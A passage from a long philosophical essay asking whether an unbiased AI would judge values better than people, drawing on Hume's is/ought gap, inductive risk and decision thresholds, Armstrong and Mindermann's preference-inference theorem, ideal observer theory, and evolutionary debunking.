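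In December, Anthropic's researchers used an internal Claude model to settle the invariant subspace problem with another counterexample. The problem is whether every transformation of a certain kind maps some smaller part of a space into itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in finitely many dimensions the answer is yes, because the transformation always maps some line into itself.

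In infinitely many dimensions there may be no such line. For example, the transformation that inserts a zero at the front of an endless list of numbers maps no line into itself. But it maps lists that begin with zero to lists that begin with zero, so those lists form an invariant subspace. Claude constructed a transformation whose only invariant subspaces are the whole space and the single point at its centre. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the proof passed three separate computer checkers. Mathematicians already knew of counterexamples in a broader class of spaces, so this one probably surprised experts less than the unit distance result did.

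A narrower objection remains, that AI solves problems but doesn't develop new theories or decide which questions are worth asking. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in August that the company's model Astra was not building new branches of mathematics, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. Gowers had guessed in May that AI would soon be good at developing theories and choosing questions too. Mathematicians can't say whether the Riemann proof contains a new theory until they understand it better. Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify it, told the Hindustan Times that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but didn't know what it was.

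### Ideas that need an experiment

In most fields a computer cannot confirm that an idea is right, so somebody has to try it. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 language technology researchers and a language model propose new projects on the same topics. Other researchers scored the proposals without knowing which ones the model had written. On a ten-point scale for novelty, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 and the human ideas 4.84. The reviewers thought the model's ideas were slightly less feasible.

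In the team's follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Reviewers' scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, and the human ideas ended up with higher scores on many of them. The model had been good at producing ideas that looked original, and the first reviewers had been poor at judging which ideas would work.

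Those models are now old, and a current one might do much better. The lesson for the third premise will probably last longer. An idea can seem new because people with experience in the field have learned to avoid it. A proposer who doesn't share the experts' assumptions will sometimes find what they overlooked and sometimes repeat mistakes they stopped making years ago. This problem is easy to miss in mathematics, because checking a proof eliminates the bad ideas.

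Machines can increasingly run the experiments as well. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si and colleagues built a system that turns a model's ideas about training language models into code and tests them. When the model used the results to revise its ideas over several rounds, it found methods that beat standard ones. This approach works best where experiments are quick and have a clear score, as in training language models. It would be harder to apply to studies of schooling, which are slow and lack a clear score.

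### Whether AI narrows the range of ideas

An idea that improves one person's work can be less useful when everyone else has it too. In the 2024 study, Si, Yang and Hashimoto had the model generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 per topic were distinct. In the 2026 experiments, training a model on the results of its own ideas improved the average idea but not the best, because the model converged on a few simple ones.

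In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 participants write very short stories, some with story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, particularly when the writers were less creative to begin with. But those stories also resembled one another more.

The same may be true of science as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published roughly three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but as a group they studied a range of topics almost 5 percent narrower. Much of this AI was software for analysing data rather than language models that suggest ideas, so the range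 may have narrowed because scientists moved towards subjects with plenty of data.

In Go, by contrast, Shin and colleagues found that games diverged from all earlier ones after fewer moves once superhuman AI appeared. Their comparison included recent games by other professionals, so novelty would have risen only briefly if everyone had adopted the same new openings. The results may differ because a Go player can invent a move and ask the program how good it is, whereas the writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment received ideas from the model. AI may encourage variety when people use it to test their own ideas and reduce it when they use it as a source of ideas.

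Variety matters because a field needs only one person to find the answer. Suppose ten researchers each pursue their own idea, and each idea has an independent 10 percent chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Now suppose all ten pursue the same suggestion from an AI system, which has a 20 percent chance of working. Each researcher has a better idea, but the field's chance of a solution falls to 20 percent. Erdős's conjecture stood for so long partly because most people who worked on it followed the same hunch. If researchers come to rely on a few similar models, they may all follow the same wrong suggestion from those models instead.

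## What makes a judgement a value judgement

The fourth premise is that a machine's advantage in forecasts and proofs extends to value judgements. Testing this requires a way to recognise value judgements, which is hard because many look like statements of fact.

Suppose a town council is considering whether to close a street to cars. An engineer predicts that closing it would prevent ten injuries a year. A planner adds that, if the councillors want to prevent ten injuries, they should close the street, because new crossings would cost more. Despite the word "should", this is also a factual claim, about the cheapest way to reach a goal that someone else has chosen. A councillor then says that ten fewer injuries are worth five extra minutes on everyone's journey to work. This is a value judgement, and two councillors could disagree about it even if they agreed on how many injuries the closure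 would prevent and how much time it would add.

### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

The philosopher David Hume made a similar distinction in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He imagined a man who sees a fruit in the distance, wrongly believes that it is delicious, and chooses a method of reaching it that won't work. The man is wrong about the object of his desire and about the means of getting it, and Hume found no third way for reasoning about action to go wrong. He thought such a man "more to be lamented than blamed", because neither mistake is a defect of character.

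Most of the cognitive biases that psychologists study lead to mistakes like these. Availability gives people false beliefs about how common something is, and overconfidence makes them choose plans that fail. A machine without these biases would know more about the fruit and how to reach it, but it couldn't learn from that whether the man ought to share it.

Hume also complained that writers on morals move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. He called the change "imperceptible" but very important, and asked writers to explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* describes the modern version, Hume's Law, as the claim that any valid argument for an evaluative conclusion, trivial cases aside, must have something evaluative in its premises. "Closing the street would prevent ten injuries" does not entail "The council ought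 to close the street", even if we add more facts about traffic. The argument also needs a premise about how much injuries and delays matter.

Hume's Law could hold even if values were a special kind of fact, so it doesn't imply that value judgements are mere opinions. Hume himself went further, writing that if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you will find motives, intentions and thoughts, but no vice until you notice your own disapproval. Someone can reject that claim and still accept the law. But if the law holds, a machine with flawless logic and unlimited non-evaluative information still needs at least one value premise from somewhere else to reach a value judgement.

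### Words that both describe and evaluate

Some words seem to both describe and evaluate. When we call a teacher's remark cruel, we normally condemn it, but we also describe it, since a remark that merely bores the class isn't cruel. Philosophers call concepts like this thick, in contrast to thin ones such as "good" and "wrong".

Philippa Foot used the word "rude" to argue that a description can entail an evaluation. She thought a remark that causes offence by showing a lack of respect is rude by definition, and calling a remark rude condemns it.

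A common reply applies the same argument to "lewd", a word that expresses values many people reject. If disrespectful offence is rude by definition, then an overt sexual display should be lewd by definition. But someone can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display and, without contradiction, see nothing wrong with it. Foot's defenders can answer that a dried plum is a prune even if someone refuses to call it one. That may show that the dance is lewd, but if "lewd" applies to it whatever anyone's values are, it is no longer clear that calling it lewd condemns it.

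John McDowell doubted that an outsider who didn't understand a community's moral outlook could learn to apply its evaluative words correctly to new cases. If he was right, no neutral checklist picks out exactly the cruel acts. A company that wants a machine to flag cruel messages would then have to rely on somebody's sense of cruelty, most likely by giving the machine examples that people had labelled. The labels would reflect those people's values.

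"Healthy" is a harder case because it sounds scientific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* describes a dispute between naturalists and constructivists. Naturalists think a disease is a bodily malfunction that makes someone's life worse. They think biology can identify the malfunction, though many concede that calling a life worse involves values. Constructivists think people first judge a condition to be bad and then look for a bodily process to explain it. The World Health Organization's definition of health, which requires complete physical, mental and social well-being, is plainly evaluative.

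Until the 1970s, most psychiatrists regarded homosexuality as a mental illness. They changed the classification after activists objected on moral grounds, not because of a new discovery. Constructivists see this as evidence that values determine what counts as a disease, while naturalists reply that psychiatrists had been failing to follow their own medical standard. In either case, a machine trained on psychiatrists' diagnoses from 1960 would probably have classed gay men as ill. If its makers had checked its answers against those diagnoses, it would have scored well, and the test would not have revealed any value judgement the diagnoses already contained.

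Doctors also treat high blood pressure as a disease, even in people without symptoms, because it raises the risk of later harm. Someone has to decide how much risk is enough to count as a disease.

### When evidence is strong enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make decisions of this kind whenever they accept or reject a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, we need more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction when they detonated it, and why they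 had thought that was sure enough.

Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists face it long before they reach a conclusion. To find out whether a chemical such as dioxin causes cancer, toxicologists compare exposed animals with unexposed ones, some of which will also develop cancer. They have to choose how large a difference counts as statistically significant. A stricter standard gives fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both errors. A false alarm may lead to needless regulation and a miss to avoidable cancers, so the choice of standard depends on how bad each outcome would be.

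For Douglas, values affect how much evidence a careful person should demand, but they are not themselves evidence. A manufacturer's wish that dioxin were harmless, for example, has no bearing on whether it is.

The same problem comes up when researchers evaluate machines. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest in which models did poorly at predicting people's life outcomes. Governments may pass up more effective policies if researchers wrongly conclude that lives are hard to predict, and may waste money on algorithms that don't work if researchers wrongly conclude the opposite.

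### The threshold for acting

The same trade-off determined when an animal should treat a shape in the grass as a snake. For any choice between two options, it can be written as a threshold for the probability. Suppose a man may have prostate cancer, and let *p* be the probability that he does. A biopsy that finds no cancer is a false alarm, with cost *F*. Failing to examine a real cancer is a miss, with cost *M*. Each cost measures how much worse the mistake is than the right decision would have been. Then

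expected cost of a biopsy = (1 − *p*) × *F*

expected cost of no biopsy = *p* × *M*

The man should have the biopsy if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*. Adding *pF* to both sides gives *p*(*F* + *M*) > *F*, or

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a patient's chance of cancer is 30 percent. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold for having a biopsy is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent, and he should have one. If missing a cancer is only twice as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or 33 percent, and he should not. Two patients can therefore agree about the risk and make opposite choices without either reasoning badly.

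The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate from a threshold how much worse one error is considered than the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical tests, describes a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20 percent or more, but not if it were lower. He must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* reports how useful a diagnostic model is at many thresholds, because a single threshold would represent only one preference. A threshold of 5 percent treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and a threshold of 30 percent treats it as about 2.33 times as bad. A hospital that installs a program with a fixed threshold adopts someone's view of that ratio, perhaps without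 discussing it.

Two numbers leave out a lot. For example, a biopsy can harm a man who does have cancer, and finding a slow-growing cancer may do him little good. When the simple analysis gives no clear answer, *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* suggests a fuller list of benefits, harms and costs. Somebody also has to judge how much each item matters.

### Leaving the costs to others

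Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, thought that scientists could avoid these value judgements. In his view, they should state how probable each hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting any, and let other people weigh the consequences. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. If the laboratory has to declare the batch safe or unsafe, no single standard of proof will suit them both. If it reports a probability, each can apply their own threshold.

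Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30 percent, and so has still decided that some evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted this problem among the most serious difficulties for his view and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal. He also conceded that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how probable they are.

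His proposal is more practical for machines. Many diagnostic models already produce a probability for every patient, and a program could easily apply a different threshold to each. Keeping the weighting of errors separate can also improve the predictions. Engineers often build the weighting into a model's training, for example by penalising a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as heavily as a false alarm. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared this with training a model on chest X-rays without the weighting and adjusting its predictions afterwards. The model adjusted afterwards did better in every run, even when both were scored with the 99-to-1 weighting. They got a similar result on a standard image-recognition test.

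They explain this by what the penalty does to learning. If a patient's real chance of pneumonia is *q*, a model trained with a common scoring rule called log loss and a 99-to-1 penalty does best to report

99*q* / (99*q* + 1 − *q*)

A patient whose real chance is 10 percent gets an answer of 92 percent, and one whose chance is 50 percent gets 99 percent. Because these answers are nearly the same, the model gains little in training by learning to tell the two patients apart. Two applications are too few to establish a general rule, but they count against the assumption that a machine must have people's values built into its training to serve them.

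Jeffrey's division of labour doesn't free the expert from value judgements. Douglas points out that scientists choose methods and classify data before they reach any result, and that the public may never hear about those choices. People also treat a scientist's word as authoritative, so she thinks scientists should consider what will happen if they are wrong.

A predicted probability also depends on which people the model treats as alike. Suppose half the men in a group have a family history of prostate cancer and a 40 percent risk, while the other half have a 20 percent risk. A model that ignores family history will give every man a figure of 30 percent, and 30 percent of them will have cancer. With a biopsy threshold of 33 percent, a man with a family history would have a biopsy only if the model used that fact. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*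 (2024) argues that developers need to justify choices like this, and that minimising average error is easier to defend to the institution and the population than to the individual. Using more facts generally improves accuracy, but people may object on moral grounds to using some of them, such as race.

### What a machine is optimised for

Even for a machine without biases, the best prediction depends on how we measure error. Suppose that nine out of ten patients at a clinic wait 10 minutes and the tenth waits 110, and a program has to give them all the same estimate. The estimate with the lowest average squared error is the mean, 20 minutes. The one with the lowest average error, ignoring direction, is 10 minutes, which is right for nine patients and 100 minutes wrong for the other. The clinic has to decide whether reducing the largest error from 100 minutes to 90 is worth making the other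 nine estimates wrong by 10 minutes each.

The choice can matter much more than that. In the bail simulations, a court could use the same predictions to reduce crime or to jail fewer people. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) argues that the people who build a system face value-laden choices throughout, because the qualities they want are usually vague and can mean very different things in practice. People may also disagree about whose objective should count. Autor and colleagues note that a diagnostic system's objective could reflect the preferences of the doctors who use it, the hospital that buys it or the company that makes it.

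Not every comparison between machines is a matter of taste. If one program misses fewer cancers than another and raises fewer false alarms, it is better no matter how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Once people have chosen a measure, how well a machine does on it is a factual question. A value judgement is unavoidable when improving one thing makes another worse.

### Favouring one's own child

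In the biopsy example, it is clear which part of the decision is a probability and which part is a judgement of how bad an outcome would be. In ordinary life, the two can be very hard to separate. Suppose a mother pays for her son's piano lessons, although she knows the same money would do far more good for a stranger's child who has no clean water. If every child's welfare should count equally, her choice is a systematic error. But most parents would consider that choice part of loving a child, and might think something was wrong with a mother who felt no such preference.

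If a mother paying for her son's music lessons believes that he is more musical than he is, an experienced teacher could correct this false belief. Suppose she accepts the correction and still pays. She is no longer making either of Hume's mistakes, because she is right about her son and about what the lessons will achieve. Anyone who still calls her choice biased is assuming that she ought to be impartial, which is a value judgement.

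A machine that was supposed to help her by removing her biases would need to know whether this preference was one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it could not find out from her behaviour alone. They describe a person in three parts:

- The policy, π, is what she would do in every possible situation.
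- The reward function, *R*, represents her values by assigning a number to each action in each situation.
- The planner, *p*, turns her values into behaviour, and includes all her biases.

A planner *p* and a reward function *R* fit her behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* that makes this true. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. So even complete knowledge of her behaviour would not rule out any values, unless the machine assumed something about how she reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of Hume's gap, with her behaviour as the "is" and her values as the "ought".

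That planner is absurd, but the problem also arises with realistic ones. Suppose a doctor orders a biopsy whenever the real risk of cancer is at least 20 percent. The threshold formula allows several explanations, including these:

| How bad she thinks a miss is, compared with a false alarm | Her estimate when the real risk is 20% | Her threshold if her estimates were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as bad | 33% | 33% |
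| Four times as bad | 20% | 20% |
| Nine times as bad | 10% | 10% |

Her behaviour is the same in every row. If a program corrected her estimates, she would order fewer biopsies in the top row and more in the bottom one. Someone who saw only which biopsies she ordered couldn't tell which of these changes would be an improvement.

The mother's behaviour is ambiguous in the same way. She may value her son more than other children and be reasoning well. Or she may value all children equally but forget about those she never sees. Or she may care about strangers less than she seems to, and give to charity only because her friends do. If a machine corrected any errors in her reasoning, she would carry on as before in the first case, give more away in the second and give less in the third.

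When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't solve the problem. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. In any reasonable programming language, these three explanations of the mother's behaviour are among the simplest:

- She wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever she wanted.
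- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid doing what she does, and always fails.

Each is little more than a description of her behaviour, which any complete explanation has to include anyway.

Even a sensible explanation has an equally simple opposite. Take the sensible pair (*p*, *R*), and define −*p* as the planner that reverses any reward function before using it, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then

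−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

The new pair has the opposite values but produces the same behaviour, and its program is only slightly longer. A machine that accepted this pair would conclude that the mother wanted her son to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the three absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail, including why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result about opposite values doesn't depend on this conjecture.

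But people work out each other's values all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that were not learned from observation alone. For example, we assume that a man who screams when he burns his hand did not want to burn it. They hope that a machine could infer the rest from a few of these assumptions and enough data.

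One could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls instead of folding. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have guessed from his confidence that he holds the only hand that beats hers. Her brain activity might show whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner, but only to someone who already knew which activity represented which.

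It is often easier to ask. The doctor could write down her estimates, and a researcher could compare them with what happened to her patients. This requires the mild assumption that she reports them honestly. The theorem therefore doesn't undermine research on anchoring or overconfidence, where people state their estimates and researchers judge them by accuracy or consistency. It is a much greater problem for a machine that has to infer what people really want from their choices. Kahneman's proposed program for choosing on someone's behalf assumes that steady tendencies reflect values and that only the variation around them is error. By that rule, a smoker who tries to quit every January and always fails must want to smoke.

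Perhaps the most attractive assumption is that a tendency is a bias if the person would want to be rid of it after understanding it. The doctor would presumably want her estimates to be accurate. The mother, told that she favours her son, would probably reply that she means to. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that how people assess their own values can change with the order of the questions. In research by Slovic and Tversky, some people changed their minds, after hearing an argument, about which choice between gambles was rational. The mother's answer might therefore depend on how someone explained her tendency to her, and a persuasive machine might be able to get whichever answer its designers had assumed she would give.

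## The argument that an unbiased reasoner would judge values better

If Hume was right, a machine can't work out what is valuable from non-evaluative facts alone. But people can't either, so the fourth premise may still be true. It requires only that a machine without human biases would judge values better than people do, perhaps starting from the same values. Bostrom made a similar claim, provided that reasoning can answer ethical questions. Philosophers who defend the idea in more detail often use the older concept of an ideal observer, an imagined judge whose reactions settle moral questions because ignorance, self-interest and inconsistency don't distort those reactions.

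### Firth's ideal observer

Roderick Firth gave the best-known account in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). His definition, which Ben-Moshe quotes in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, is that an ethical word applies to something if any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. On the usual reading, an act is right if the observer would approve of it. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, list six conditions that make the observer ideal:

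1. It is omniscient about non-ethical facts.
2. It is omnipercipient, meaning that it can imagine and use all those facts at once.
3. It is disinterested, with no special stake in any particular person or thing.
4. It is dispassionate, so emotion doesn't sway it.
5. It is consistent.
6. It is normal in all other respects, like an average human being.

The facts have to be non-ethical because the theory would otherwise be circular, as Taliaferro (2005) explains in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*. We would learn from it only that an act is right if someone who knows what is right approves of it.

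A machine can come closer to omniscience than a person can, though no machine is omniscient. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall, 2006) notes that these theories commonly require at least full information about the case being judged, and a machine can read in full the documents that a busy judge would skim. Omnipercipience is harder to assess. A machine may be able to use a thousand patients' records at once, but Firth's observer also imagines what those facts are like, and nobody knows whether any machine can imagine pain.

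A machine has no children to favour and no house that might lose value. It may still not be disinterested, because training can make it favour answers that please its users or suit the company that built it. A fixed formula can easily be consistent, but the language models whose opinions depended on which option came first were not. If a machine has no emotions, it is dispassionate by default.

Normality is the condition a machine clearly fails. This matters because the other five conditions only remove sources of error, and Firth relied on ordinary human nature to determine what the observer approves of. A machine could know every non-ethical fact, favour nobody, feel nothing and never contradict itself, and still approve of cruelty or have no reaction to it.

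Impartiality also leaves important choices unsettled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) discusses Bernard Gert's definition, under which someone is impartial towards a group in some respect if their actions in that respect are not influenced by which members benefit or suffer. The definition doesn't specify the group or the respect, so somebody has to choose them. A father who promised an heirloom to one son but tosses a coin for it is impartial between his sons, but wrong to ignore the promise.

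Choosing whose interests to count can matter even more. Ben-Moshe, building on Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator, describes a slaveholding society in which a spectator might weigh interests fairly but count only the slaveholders as people. Ben-Moshe argues that a spectator who represents any person at all would have to include the slaves. That is surely right, but it is a moral claim, and it doesn't settle how much the interests of animals count. A machine without favouritism would still need to answer that question.

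### An adviser that applies the user's principles

Giubilini and Savulescu avoid some of these problems by letting people supply the values. Their proposed program, the artificial moral advisor, would gather facts, weigh them by its user's principles and recommend what to do. Someone who cares about the environment could ask it which bin to put an empty cup in, and someone who cares about animals could ask where to eat. If a user had no explicit moral theory, the program could infer rules from the user's answers to its questions about particular cases.

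Each recommendation amounts to "If these are your principles, you ought to do this." That is a claim about means, like the planner's when he or she told the councillors how to prevent ten injuries. So the advisor's main advantages would be knowing more facts and applying principles more evenly. The fourth premise is fairly safe if it is limited to these advantages.

Giubilini and Savulescu use outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s to illustrate the need for such help. Governments responded with military quarantines, which they had not used against HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, although those diseases cause more illness and death. Giubilini and Savulescu see this as a failure to apply the widely accepted principle that governments should not restrict liberty unnecessarily. But malaria doesn't normally spread directly from person to person, so a quarantine would do little against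 it. A good advisor would have to notice relevant differences between cases as well as inconsistencies.

The advisor could also lead people to change their principles. Suppose a woman tells it that she wants to do as much good as possible, and it advises her to give away half her income. She might decide to give a third, or conclude that she doesn't believe in maximising the good after all. Philosophers call this the search for reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and particular judgements until they fit together. The advisor would have shown her a conflict she had overlooked, but its facts and consistency wouldn't determine whether she should revise her principle or her judgement about how much to give.

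A program that serves anyone's principles would also serve a psychopath's. Giubilini and Savulescu propose moral filters, chosen with the help of a group of moral experts, to stop the program from advising people to, for example, kill or steal. This is sensible, but it means someone other than the user has to decide which values are acceptable. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) point out in *Artificial Moral Advisors* that even a filter against racial discrimination could conflict with a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses.

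Liu and colleagues' deeper objection is that people don't have a stable set of values to enter. What people care about varies with the situation and with how they think about it, and there is no bias-free moment when they can report their true values. The paper argues that this flexibility may be useful because no fixed set of rules suits every situation. The objection is strong against a program that a user configures once, but weaker against one that only points out particular conflicts. Someone who believes in equality doesn't need a complete list of her values to see that a racist intuition has wrongly affected her judgement.

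### What people would judge if they knew more

A more ambitious program would predict how a person's judgement would change under better conditions. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient should receive a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. The paper proposes asking many people, including doctors, which features of patients should and should not affect such decisions. People would then choose between imaginary patients, and a program would learn how each person weighs the features.

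The program would next correct for ignorance. Suppose 70 percent of people who read a short description of two patients would give the kidney to the first, but only 40 percent of similar people would if they also learned that it would probably fail in his body. The difference shows how much the missing fact affected the first group's judgement. Experimenters could measure the effect of confusion similarly, by varying how many features they describe.

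A claim by Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court, inspired this method. In 1972 he argued that Americans knew little about the death penalty and would find it unacceptable if they were better informed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study that supported him. So researchers can partly check a prediction about what better-informed people would think by informing some of them. They can't check predictions about the very long deliberation that Bostrom had in mind in this way.

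Ideal observer theories differ on what such a prediction would show. Kawall defends the view that an act is right *because* an ideal observer would approve of it. On this view, a perfect prediction of the observer's reaction could not be wrong about ethics. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat the reaction only as evidence of what is right, and think even an ideal observer may sometimes be mistaken. They want the surgeon to reconsider if the program disagrees with him.

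Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) extended the idea from one person to everyone. It proposed that a powerful AI should work out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were, and then act where those improved wishes agree. The LessWrong Wiki's entry of the same name illustrates this with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when you know the diamond is in box B. If you want to help Fred, you should give him box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known.

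Fred's case is easy because his goal stays the same. But reflection can also change people's goals, which is part of why extrapolating our values appeals to Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. An AI with today's values fixed in it would end moral progress, whereas one that extrapolated our values might not. They also hope that extrapolation would make people's values more alike. For example, if two men want to worship different gods and both learn that neither exists, their wishes may become more similar.

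Muehlhauser and Helm admit that it isn't clear whose values to extrapolate, by what method, or how far they would converge. Correcting a false belief may not help when people rank real goods differently. Suppose that three people have reflected as much as they could wish and rank the uses of a town's surplus as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | schools | clinics | parks |
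| Ben | clinics | parks | schools |
| Carla | parks | schools | clinics |

Two of the three people prefer schools to clinics, two prefer clinics to parks, and two prefer parks to schools. Whatever the town chose, a majority would prefer another option. An AI could predict all three rankings perfectly and still not find a wish that all three share.

The result of reflection may also depend on its path, since even the order of questions can affect how people assess their own values. A designer who chose one path would need a reason to think it better than the others, and that reason would itself be a value judgement.

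### Evidence that moral intuitions go wrong

All these proposals assume that people's current value judgements contain errors. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. That is 4 cents per bird for the smallest number and about 0.04 cents for the largest. Kahneman and others later suggested that people imagine a single bird soaked in oil and put a price on the feeling, which is much the same regardless of the number of birds.

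Psychologists call this insensitivity to scale, and a machine that multiplied the value of one bird by the number of birds would not show it. But nobody in the survey contradicted themselves, because each person was asked about only one number. People who see several numbers side by side usually offer more for the larger ones. The survey also described the three numbers of birds as much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent, and about 2 percent of the population. Someone who cared more about the survival of the species than about individual birds might reasonably have offered similar amounts for all three.

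So the survey shows a mistake only if the people in it believe that each bird matters. Many of them probably do, and would be embarrassed to learn that their concern for each bird had fallen by a factor of about 90. A machine could make their offers consistent with that belief, but the belief would have to come from them.

Disgust is another possible source of error. Giubilini and Savulescu cite research in which people who were easily disgusted were more likely to condemn homosexuality, although disgust need not reflect anything morally relevant about homosexuality. Muehlhauser and Helm cite experiments in which a faint bad smell, or whether people felt clean, affected their moral judgements, but these effects now look doubtful. In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the experiments on disgust unrelated to the act being judged. They found a small effect, which may disappear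 after allowing for journals' preference for positive results. Moral judgement may therefore be steadier than some advocates of machine advice assumed.

### Evolutionary debunking

Some philosophers think that moral intuitions are unreliable because of where they came from. Peter Singer's *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) discusses two cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it is right to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, but wrong to push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Singer attributes the difference to evolution. For most of our history, people could harm each other only at close range, so we evolved a strong emotional reaction to pushing someone but not to pulling a switch. He thinks we should disregard this reaction because it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was available to our ancestors.

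Bayes' rule shows what kind of argument this is. Let *T* be the claim that pushing the stranger is wrong, and *I* the fact that people have the intuition that it is wrong. Then

P(*T* | *I*) / P(not *T* | *I*) = [P(*I* | *T*) / P(*I* | not *T*)] × [P(*T*) / P(not *T*)]

If evolution would have given people the intuition whether or not it was true, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the intuition doesn't change the probability of *T*. Debunking therefore shows that our reaction is no evidence that pushing the stranger is wrong, but it doesn't show that pushing the stranger is right. Beliefs about tigers are different, because an animal that wrongly believed there was no tiger nearby was more likely to be eaten.

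Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) applies a similar argument to values in general. Charles Darwin imagined that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Street asks those who believe in moral truths independent of us how natural selection was related to those truths. If it was unrelated, our values could be correct only by a remarkable coincidence. If selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths, that would explain the match, but a simpler explanation is that parents who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not caring for children was truly good.

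This makes debunking hard to use selectively. If it undermines the intuition about the footbridge, it may also undermine the belief that suffering is bad, and then a machine would have no values left to reason from. In later work with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, Singer argues that the principle of equal concern for everyone survives debunking, because natural selection would not have favoured concern for distant strangers. Critics can reply that people reached this principle by extending an evolved concern for family and neighbours.

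Even if the principle is true, it may not determine what each person should do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Nagel accepts that everyone's good is equally important from the point of view of the universe. But he questions whether that point of view should govern our decisions, since each of us also has our own life to lead.

David Enoch offers a different reply to Street. If survival is at least somewhat good, then natural selection pushed people towards a true belief when it made them value survival. This explanation assumes a value judgement to defend our value judgements. But we can't show that our eyes are reliable without using our senses either, so ruling out every defence of this kind would be too demanding.

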